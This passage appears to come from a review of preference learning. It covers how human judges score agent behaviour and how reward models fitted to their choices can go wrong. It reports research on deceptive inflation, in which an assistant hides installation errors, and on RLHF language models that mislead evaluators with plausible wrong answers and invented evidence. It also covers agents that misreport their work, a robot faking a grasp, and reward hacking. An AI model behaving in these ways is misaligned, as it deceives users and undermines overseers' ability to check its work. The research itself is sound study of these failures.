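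If the grid really has a dead end, a learner using bootstrapped return can attribute the preference for the left to a mistaken belief about the grid. A learner that uses regret and assumes the judge knows the grid would conclude that the judge values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, bootstrapped return can separate what judges want from what they believe. They tested this on two simulated judges with the same goal but different beliefs about whether a robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the goal from either judge's choices, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reach an average error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from people.

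Bootstrapped return can also rank behaviour differently from regret when the judge's beliefs are correct, because it doesn't adjust for where the agent started. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1 and arriving earns 50. One van starts 2 steps from its destination and drives 2 steps the wrong way. Another starts 10 steps away and drives 2 steps the right way. The first van has the higher bootstrapped return, 44 against 40, even though it also has the higher regret, 4 against 0.

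| Van | Partial return | Bootstrapped return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts near, drives the wrong way | −2 | −2 + 46 = 44 | 4 |
| Starts far away, drives the right way | −2 | −2 + 42 = 40 | 0 |

Bootstrapped return favours the van that is still closer to its destination, and regret favours the one that drove well. The weights fitted to people's choices in the delivery game predict an almost even split between the two vans. These weights describe the whole group, so each person may combine the two rules, or some may follow one and some the other.

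The future a judge imagines may also depend on the agent. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes that judges expect the agent to carry on as it has been behaving. If a van has circled the same block three times, a judge who expects a fourth lap will give it little credit for being one street from its destination. Assmus and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour this way is easier for people than working out the best possible decisions. However, they make this assumption for their training method and do not present it as a finding about people.

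Some evidence suggests that people look ahead. Marklund and Van Roy point out that when Christiano and colleagues fitted reward models to people's choices, the models counted rewards that the agent had not yet earned. But it is hard to tell from a choice whether someone values an immediate benefit or expects a later one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and an assistant that guesses wrong could serve her badly.

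### A lottery ticket

The van in the original delivery game always went where the driver sent it, so good decisions reliably led to good positions. Knox and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that regret can in this case describe both people who judge results and people who judge decisions. Their earlier experiment is therefore evidence that people consider more than the points collected in a clip, but it cannot show whether they judge results or decisions.

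With chance involved, regret needs a more general formula:

regret = sum over all steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where Q*(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect on average if it takes action a in state s and makes the best decisions afterwards. What actually happened after the action does not appear in the brackets, so luck cannot make a decision better or worse.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. The average prize is $1, so buying the ticket loses $1 on average. The table compares the rules for four clips, assuming nothing else of value follows the draw. One column is for a judge who overestimates the odds and values an unused ticket at $5.

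| What the clip shows | Partial return | Bootstrapped return, correct odds | Bootstrapped return, odds overestimated | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent buys one, clip ends before the draw | −2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent buys one and loses | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent buys one and wins | 98 | 98 | 98 | 1 |

A judge who follows partial return or bootstrapped return will almost always pick the agent with the winning ticket over the agent that kept its money. A judge who follows regret will pick the agent that kept its money 73% of the time, and will rate the winner and the loser equally. Partial return and bootstrapped return differ only on the clip that ends before the draw, because partial return gives no value to a ticket that hasn't been drawn yet.

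Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge in either way, depending on their training and how researchers put the question.

### Outcome bias

Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) reports five experiments in which students read about decisions that other people had made under uncertainty and learned how each had turned out. Some decisions were medical, such as a doctor's choice to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients, and others were gambles for money. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. When asked, students said that results should not affect their ratings.

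This is difficult to reconcile with regret as a complete account of judgement. The students were rating the quality of someone's thinking, a question that should have directed them to the decision, and the result still influenced them. In the gambling cases, they also rated the thinking as better when the option the person had rejected turned out badly. None of the rules above includes what would have happened otherwise. (Regret in the technical sense compares a decision with the best one available at the time, not with the one that would have worked out best in hindsight.)

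Results might matter more to people choosing between clips of a robot than they did to the students, who rated written descriptions. A clip rarely shows how likely the robot was to drop a cup, so a judge who sees the cup fall can reasonably infer that the grip was poor. Using the result this way is not a bias, because it gives the judge information that the students already had.

### What data from uncertain tasks could show

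Judges may respond to both decisions and luck, so a useful experiment would measure how much weight luck gets. One way to write this is

score = −regret + λ × luck,

where luck is how much better things turned out than the agent's actions would have led to on average. If λ is 0, only decisions count. If λ is 1, results count in full, and the score equals the partial return plus the change in the value of the agent's position. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this the change in expected return. For clips that start in the same place, it ranks them exactly as bootstrapped return does for a judge with accurate expectations.

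The most informative pairs would compare a good decision that had bad luck with a bad decision that had good luck. Suppose one van makes the best decision but ends up 3 points worse off than expected, while another makes a decision with a regret of 2 and ends up 4 points better off than expected. If λ is the weight a judge gives to luck, their scores are −3λ and −2 + 4λ, which are equal when λ is about 0.29. Judges who give luck less weight than this should prefer the first van, and those who give it more should prefer the second. Pairs with other numbers would narrow down the weight.

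Researchers would also need some clips that end before the result is known, to separate partial return from bootstrapped return, and some pairs with different starting positions. They should ask judges what they expect to happen next, because bootstrapped return depends on those expectations. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a judge who overestimates the odds of success for one who likes risk.

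The closest recent data come from the version of the van game with tunnels. Entering a tunnel is a good decision when the van is far from its destination, because it will probably come out closer, and a bad decision when the van is already near. A van can therefore enter a tunnel unwisely and still come out in a better place, and a test of the rules needs such cases. But the experiment compared different wordings of the question, with a small group for each, so it cannot settle how much weight people give to luck when nobody is trying to influence them.

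Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that researchers could deliberately collect judgements of both results and decisions. An agent can learn from judgements of results that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and from judgements of decisions not to buy a ticket.

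## When behaviour that looks right fails the task

In an early preference-learning experiment, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes the same research as the paper by Christiano and colleagues, reports that this tricked the people comparing clips. Judges who cared only about results would have made the same mistake, because the hand hid whether the robot had grasped the object.

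A reward model learns from judges' choices, which depend on what the judges can see. If a real grasp and an apparent one look the same on screen, judges will choose them equally often, and the reward model will learn to score them about equally. The agent then tends to learn whichever is easier, without needing any intention to deceive. Giving the reward model the exact position of the hand would not solve the problem, because it would still learn from the judges' choices to reward positions that look like a grasp.

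The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. They concluded more generally that their method was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". The animation critic whose scores rose while the actions became harder to recognise had a similar weakness, because its judges had never seen the prompts.

### Judges who see only part of what happens

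Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what preference learning produces when judges have a partial view. They assume that a judge considers everything that could have happened, given what was visible, and averages over the possibilities:

apparent return = sum over possible trajectories of P(trajectory | what the judge saw) × true return.

The judge then chooses between clips with the logistic rule, using apparent returns in place of true ones. With unlimited choices, training favours the agent with the highest average apparent return. An agent's behaviour can differ from the best behaviour in two ways:

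- In deceptive inflation, the judge overestimates the agent's performance by more, on average, and the agent's apparent return is higher as a result.
- In overjustification, the judge underestimates the agent's performance by less, but the agent achieves this at the expense of its true return.

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software while the judge reads a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it with error messages switched off. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not error messages are switched off. If the log does not mention the package, the judge has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or failed and hid the error.

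Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping the package is worth 0 and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A hidden failure is worse, at −7, because the user does not know that anything is broken. The table shows the average return for two judges who differ in how likely they think a silent log is to mean a hidden failure.

| What the assistant does | True return | Apparent return, judge suspects 10% | Apparent return, judge suspects 90% |
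|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the package | 0 | −0.7 | −6.3 |
| Installs it and shows any error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it and hides any error | −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.15 |

The trusting judge values a silent log at −0.7 and an error message at −5. Training on this judge's choices therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, although hiding them has the lowest true return of the three. The judge would prefer an error message only if it were more than 71% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

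Overjustification can happen when success produces no visible output. Some packages print nothing if they install correctly, so a suspicious judge may assume that the assistant skipped them. The assistant can avoid this by printing a long log, which gives the judge an accurate picture but is something the judge would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. A robot that exaggerates its movements to make its goal clear could make the same mistake if nobody needed to know the goal early.

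Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these faults must appear whenever training on partial views favours an agent that is worse than the best one. The favoured agent has a higher apparent return than the best agent but a lower true return, so the gap between its apparent and true return must be larger. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the favoured agent must have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the judge.

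A judge who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled on average, even without seeing anything it did, but real judges don't meet both conditions. Researchers could correct for the judge's partial view if they knew what the judge believed. Lang and colleagues tested this correction in four simulated cases. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while the corrected version found it in three cases, once by luck. In the fourth, the judge's choices gave too little information to show that hiding errors was wrong.

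### Language models that became more convincing

A judge reading a language model's answer can see all of it but may not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as preference learning with language models is usually called. They compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks where they could establish the right answer separately.

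In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

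Wen and colleagues trained the models on proxies for these people's verdicts. For reading, they used two reward models, one fitted to earlier judgements of the same kind of task and one fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
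|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's wrong answers were more convincing than its earlier ones. In the first row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

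The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazier. But those programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious faults that people look for first. One of them passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the fault easy to find. In the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence.

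As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, which shows that an agent can get better at a task without its judges noticing. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers grew much less than before, which suggests that the flawed reward caused much of the original effect. In the reading task, training on correctness rewarded the right choice and ignored the argument, so the arguments were generally unconvincing and people often said they were unsure.

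These models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, and the time limits were strict. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern a year later. After preference training, the share of a model's answers that received the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the training also produced more empty rhetoric, more vague qualifiers, more unverified claims and more paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. The two increases occurred together, but this does not prove that evaluators liked the answers because they were misleading.

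### People who check an agent's work

Software agents that browse the web or write code add a further difficulty, because they take dozens of steps that nobody wants to watch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Most often, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate, and only three of the six people who encountered this error noticed it. In another task, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping basket, although the basket contained only two.

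The second study compared different summaries of an agent's finished work. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked "reasonable". Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of this difference may be due to the tasks. Still, it suggests a weakness in judging agents by their decisions. A sensible plan is some evidence of success, but an agent can follow one and still misread a price.

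Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list of requirements. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). The better-organised evidence also made the agent's work look more trustworthy, whether or not it was right. When people wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7, up from 3.64 with the ordinary display.

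Even people employed to label success sometimes mistake a failed run for a successful one. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 web-agent runs that human annotators had marked as successful and judged that eight had failed. In one, the agent had to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It chose one with a phone screenshot, which looks similar enough to be accepted at a glance.

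Experienced users seem to be aware of the problem. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure, including agents misrepresenting what they did, and asked 73 users about them. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are impressions, and nobody can report a failure they never discovered, so the study cannot measure how often agents successfully hide their mistakes.

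*TOM-SWE* (2025) found that users were usually more satisfied when a coding agent solved the task, with a correlation of 0.74 between satisfaction and success. It also examined 44 failed attempts with high satisfaction scores and concluded that the scores rewarded a good process and that nobody had been misled about the outcome. A high score for a failed attempt can therefore be an informed opinion about effort, and it is a problem only if a developer treats it as a measure of success.

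*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found that user ratings and official task checks disagreed in both directions. A language model played 44 users, who phrased tasks in their own words and rated the results. Of 646 runs that met every requirement of the original task, only 62.7% received the top rating, and 25.9% received 3 out of 5 or less. In another run, the simulated user had asked to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending the offer and failed the official check, but the user gave it full marks. In that case, the user's rating was a better measure of success than the check. Real people might give different ratings, however, since one model played every user.

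Users' preferences also differ from benchmark results. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, collected star ratings for 1,747 sessions with a coding agent. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of task. Chen and colleagues did not check whether each rated session had succeeded, so users may have valued something other than success or may have had different problems to solve. Only about 5% of sessions received a rating.

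### Effective behaviour that looks wrong

The opposite error is to reject effective behaviour because it looks odd. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, move 37, that was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. If it had learned only from people's choices between clips of play, moves like this might have been trained out of it. It had learned partly from winning and losing games against itself, so it could find moves that experts would not have approved of.

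Coding agents may face a similar problem when they work slowly. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 attempts by 19 agents to fix 500 real bugs. Among attempts at the same bug, successful ones took more steps than failed ones, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. The successful attempts were longer for 63% of the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not. A long attempt can still look like a bad sign, because each agent's failed attempts were between 14% and 112% longer than its successful ones across all bugs. This is because hard bugs take longer and agents fail on them more often.

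Agents that waited longer before their first edit fixed more bugs (a correlation of 0.68), while those that spent more of their first ten steps editing fixed fewer (−0.78). These correlations are across different agents, so they may arise because stronger models both read more first and are better at fixing bugs, and making a weak agent wait might not help it.

The study did not measure whether people approved of the agents' behaviour. A judge who dislikes wasted effort might prefer an agent that starts editing at once to one that spends nine steps reading files, but a programmer might see the reading as good practice. An experiment could show people the first ten steps of both kinds of attempt, ask which looks better, and compare their choices with which attempts succeeded.

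Expert reviews measure more directly how often people turn down successful work. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of these. Even after an adjustment for this inconsistency, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automated tests.

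Reviewers rejected about a third of the previously accepted fixes when they reviewed them again. Some of this may be because standards had changed, or because reviewers could not discuss improvements with the author as they normally would. Some of the AI fixes they rejected were merely untidy, but others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem, and the tests had missed these failures.

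Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in these projects are sometimes too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than to accept every correct solution. When a judge and a test disagree, researchers have to look at the work itself to find out which is wrong.

### When appearance is a good guide

Judging by appearance is most reliable when the result is visible and easy to check. The evaluators who compared robot arms at seven universities could see whether an object was in the right place, and their preferences matched their progress scores in 89% of comparisons. It is much less reliable when success depends on something out of sight, such as the far side of an object or a price on a page that nobody opened. Judgements are also more reliable when the judge can check the result without relying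 on the agent's account.

The features that judges respond to should also have some connection with success. A jolting arm is more likely to spill a drink, so judges who prefer smooth motion will often favour the better delivery. But for the game-playing agents that reached their targets equally quickly, judges' opinions of how human they looked gave no useful information about their skill.

How strongly approval indicates success also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose judges approve 75% of correct programs, a figure invented for this example, and approve wrong ones at the rates Wen and colleagues measured before and after training. The table shows how many of the approved programs would be correct.

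| Share of all programs that are correct | Approved programs that are correct, before training | Approved programs that are correct, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | 61% |
| 20% | 39% | 28% |

Approval is good evidence that a program is correct if the agent usually succeeds, even when the judges are fairly easy to fool. If the agent usually fails, most approved programs are wrong. Training on approval weakens this evidence in every row, because it teaches the agent to make mistakes that judges miss.

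Judges who were reliable before training may therefore be unreliable afterwards, even though they judge in the same way. Developers can detect this by thoroughly checking a random sample of the agent's work at several points during training. If approval keeps rising while the share of correct work stays the same, the agent is probably learning to make its work look better without improving it.

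## Whether a model of the judge can predict what preference learning produces

If people's choices follow a hidden cost function, researchers should be able to fit that function to a judge's choices between clips and use it to predict how an agent trained on those choices will behave. For the cup-carrying arm, they might predict that it will deliver the cup smoothly but slowly, or that it will learn to hover beside the person without letting go. Developers could then change the question or the clips before paying for the training.

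Researchers can test a model of the judge by asking it to predict three things, each harder than the last:

- held-out choices, which are choices between clips that the researchers did not use for fitting
- which of several trained agents people will prefer
- new faults, before training starts

Most published results concern held-out choices, such as the 85% that the critic for animated figures predicted correctly.

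### The backflip

The simulated backflip from 2017 is an early comparison between people's choices and a written rule. OpenAI set the robot that had learned from about 900 choices beside one trained on a reward that the researchers had spent two hours writing. Both robots managed the flip, but the researchers found the second "a lot less elegant". Their reward was

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed),

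where joint effort is the motor commands multiplied by the speeds of the joints. The formula describes a backflip reasonably well but has no term for landing or for smoothness. The robot trained on choices learned to land upright and flip again.

This is weak evidence that nobody could write down the judge's criterion. The researchers both made the choices and judged the results, and with another hour's work on the formula they might have added a term for landing. They also did not predict how either robot would move.

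### The acrobatic drone

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, measured how often a hand-written reward matched a person's judgement of a drone flying powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. The reward favoured speed along a target circle and penalised jerky commands and drifting out of the circle's plane.

A single annotator compared pairs of 1.25-second simulated clips, gave 1,000 usable answers, and could not decide on another 64 pairs. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

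| | Annotator preferred clip 1 | Annotator preferred clip 2 | Annotator called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward higher for clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Hand-written reward higher for clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding ties, the annotator and the reward agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%. The 2025 paper describes this as agreement with the "reward model" in one place and with the hand-written reward in another. The 2026 version, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, makes clear that it means the hand-written reward. The figure therefore does not measure how well a model fitted to the annotator's choices would predict new ones.

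Merk and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the limits of hand-written rewards, but there are other possible causes. Their method selects many pairs on which its reward networks disagree, and these are probably close calls. The annotator may also have been inconsistent, which nobody measured. Suppose the annotator would give the same answer to a repeated pair 70% of the time. If mistakes are equally likely on every pair, even a perfect model of the annotator's taste would match only 82% of their choices.

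The drone trained on the annotator's choices still flew the powerloop, in simulation and as a real 220-gram aircraft. It also learned a vertical figure of eight, for which the researchers had written no reward. But drones trained on the hand-written reward, or on choices generated from it, flew the powerloop too. The annotator's choices and the hand-written reward differed on 39% of pairs, yet both produced a working manoeuvre. The difference may have affected how the flights looked, but no independent judges compared them.

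The formula, not the annotator, supplied the choices behind the paper's main performance result. The new training method reached 88.4% of the score of a drone trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for the standard method. Each figure averages three runs, and the runs varied widely.

Merk and colleagues also warn that the camera angle affects how good a manoeuvre looks. From the side, a viewer can see whether the loop is round but may miss the drone drifting towards the camera, while from the front the drift is obvious but the roundness is hard to see. The annotator could not see the drone's energy use from any angle. A forecast based on these choices would therefore have to account for the camera angle as well as the annotator.

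### Why predicting choices is not enough

Two reward models can predict choices about equally well and still produce very different agents. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same language model with two reward models that had similar accuracy on standard tests. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on separate tests kept improving in one run and collapsed in the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that a reward model with a better test score did not necessarily produce a better language model. Training on a small reward model raised scores mainly by making answers longer.

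These results make sense because held-out pairs usually come from ordinary behaviour, whereas training searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose one clip in 1,000 contains a fault that a reward model mistakenly gives top marks, and the model is otherwise perfect. Only about 0.2% of held-out pairs include such a clip, so the model's accuracy is at least 99.8%. But an agent that generates 1,000 clips and keeps the highest-scoring one will pick a faulty clip 63% of the time. With 5,000 clips, this rises to 99%.

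Held-out tests are still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on them is necessary for good training but not sufficient, and finds that it is a better guide when a system only has to pick the best of several answers. Accuracy matters most among the best answers. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a reward model that ranked the top 10% of answers correctly gave results close to the best possible, even though it misjudged the rest. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a test whose scores correlate with the quality of the trained model much better than those of other tests. All this work is on language models, but a test for robots could also focus on the clips that the reward model scores highest.

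### Faults from assuming the wrong kind of judge

Researchers can sometimes predict the fault that a mistaken assumption about judges will cause. Suppose judges choose by regret (how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best available), but developers assume they choose by partial return. Knox and colleagues show that the fitted scores then approximate each action's advantage, which is its regret with the sign reversed. The advantage is 0 for the best action in any situation and negative for every other action.

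An agent that treats exact advantages as rewards will still make the best decisions. Knox and colleagues suggest this is why preference learning often works well despite a poor assumption about judges. But the fitted scores can all be too high or too low by the same amount, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length.

In a delivery task where every step has a reward of −1, a step towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a step away has an advantage of −2. The table shows what happens when the fitted scores are too high.

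| Added to every step | Step towards | Step away | One step away and back | Best plan for the van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Arrive |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Arrive |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Drive back and forth forever |

All three rows fit the judges' choices equally well. In the last one, the van earns 1 each time it drives away and back, so it never has a reason to arrive.

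Knox and colleagues turned this into a general rule. The agent will keep circling if the best loop has a positive total score, and it will finish if every loop has a negative total. They tested the rule in 1,080 simulated runs by comparing agents that treated the scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the rule correctly predicted the better one in 73 of them.

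This rule comes close to predicting a fault before the agent trains. However, simulated judges made all the choices, and the researchers seem to have tested the rule on the same 90 small grid worlds they drew it from. They also do not yet know what makes the best loop positive or negative, so they can apply the rule only after fitting the scores.

Marklund and colleagues predict a different fault when judges choose by bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the future reward they expect. A reward model fitted to their choices can treat a means as an end. The researchers' example has three states, which we can think of as stages of a cup delivery. A robot waits for an order (reward 0), holds the cup (−1), delivers it (20) and goes back to waiting. Judges like clips that end with the robot holding the cup, because a delivery normally follows. The reward model might therefore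 give holding the cup a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Chance of an order at each step | Learned reward per step if it delivers | Learned reward per step if it keeps holding the cup | What it learns to do | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.21 | 1 | Keep holding the cup | −1 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 | Deliver | 1.58 |

When orders are rare, delivering the cup means a long wait for the next one, so the robot earns more by never letting go. Delivering it would have given a true reward of 0.19 per step. The fault disappears when the chance of an order is above 1 in 19. Researchers therefore need to know about the task as well as the judge to predict the fault.

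Similarly, in earlier research on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed indefinitely on the top rung of a ladder that the player has to climb to reach a key.

Judges who follow regret would not lead the robot to keep holding the cup, because they would count each needless step of holding it as a mistake. In the van experiment, people's choices fell between regret and bootstrapped return, so it is unclear which fault developers should expect from real judges.

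### Training too hard on a reward model

Even a reward model based on the right kind of judge will contain errors, because it learns from a limited number of choices. An agent trained on the model first improves and then may start to exploit these errors, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large reward model played the part of the judges. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers tracked the large model's "gold" score as they optimised answers for the smaller models' scores. They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. The gold score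 followed

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers is from the original. A higher α makes the score rise faster at first, and a higher β makes it fall sooner. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). The next table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

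| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000. The formula then correctly predicted how much the score would fall for n up to 60,000, but it did not predict what the answers would get wrong.

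Because the gold score fell, the errors can't all have been ordinary random noise. With only random noise, the gold score would have grown more slowly than the smaller model's score, but it would have kept growing.

More choices help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

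√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If the proportion were exact, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise the improvement by only about 40%. The formula also suggests how far to train, because letting K grow much beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log M without the square root fitted almost as well. As in the earlier study, a large reward model supplied the choices, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences for future work.

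In some cases, training never improves the true reward. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. This reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, consistent with the paper's mathematical analysis. The researchers had designed the reward around those features, so they knew where to look for the fault.

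Developers can limit over-optimisation by collecting new choices as the agent changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected choices only at the start of training, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to keep the ball in play without trying to score. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the reward model had to estimate the value of situations nobody had judged, and could overestimate it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. Forecasting has a similar difficulty, because a cost function fitted at the start has to predict people's reactions to behaviour they have never seen.

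### Simulated judges

One way to forecast what preference learning will produce is to train an agent on choices made by a program that imitates the judge. The simplest such program is a formula, and Christiano and colleagues compared people with one that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. For training simulated robots, people's choices were usually at least half as useful as the formula's and at most equally useful. People did better than the formula at teaching a four-legged robot, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, they rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, which helped the agent learn. In the game Q*bert, the agent trained on people's choices never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. The formula predicted the usual result reasonably well but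 could not have predicted these exceptions.

Newer simulated judges are language models that follow written rules. In Chen, Lin and colleagues' *MAPL* (2026), a language model compared numerical recordings of a four-legged robot's movements. Its instructions described three criteria: matching the commanded speed, staying stable and moving smoothly. When the model gave one overall verdict, it agreed with an expert's formula on 63% of 100 pairs. When it judged each criterion separately, with repeated questions, it agreed with the corresponding part of the formula on 88% for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. Robots trained on the separate verdicts did as well as or better than those trained on the expert's formula.

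But the researchers did not compare the language model with people. They also chose the weights for combining the criteria, and on flat ground they gave speed 15 times the weight of smoothness. Those weights are the hidden part of a judge's cost function, so the experiment shows that a language model can apply a criterion someone has written down, but not that it can discover the criterion people use.

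Simulated judges that use images can miss how a movement happened. *Robometer* (2026) describes an earlier method, RL-VLM-F, that compares only the last frame of each clip. It could not distinguish the smooth cup delivery from the halting one, since both end with the cup in the same place. *PRIMT* (2025) checked simulated judges against human experts and found that image-based models were generally more accurate when the clips looked less alike.

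Models can agree closely with people on easier questions. In *R³* (2026), three models matched the majority vote of three people on 90, 91 and 93 of 100 items. The people themselves matched it on 94.7 items on average, although each person's own vote counted towards the majority. The items were written answers about scenes, and judging whether a movement looks right may be harder.

### A forecasting test

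A forecast of the cup-carrying arm could test all three kinds of prediction. Before any agent trains on people's choices, the researchers would publish:

- the question, the camera angle, the length of the clips and how they will recruit judges
- a cost function with its weights, fitted to choices from an earlier set of clips
- the training method, the number of runs and when training will stop
- the order in which people will prefer the trained agents
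- a list of possible faults, with a measurable definition and a probability for each

To prepare the forecast, they would train agents in simulation on choices generated by the cost function. They would then train five kinds of agent on real people's choices, changing one condition each time. For example, one group of judges might see the arm from another angle, and another might see only clips that end before the delivery. Each kind would need several runs because the drone results varied so much between runs.

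New judges would compare the finished agents without knowing how they had been trained. This step could follow *R2S-Eval* (2026), which compares videos of different robot controllers doing the same task from the same starting position, then uses the logistic rule to turn the choices into a ranking. A vision-language model makes the choices in that paper, but people could make them here.

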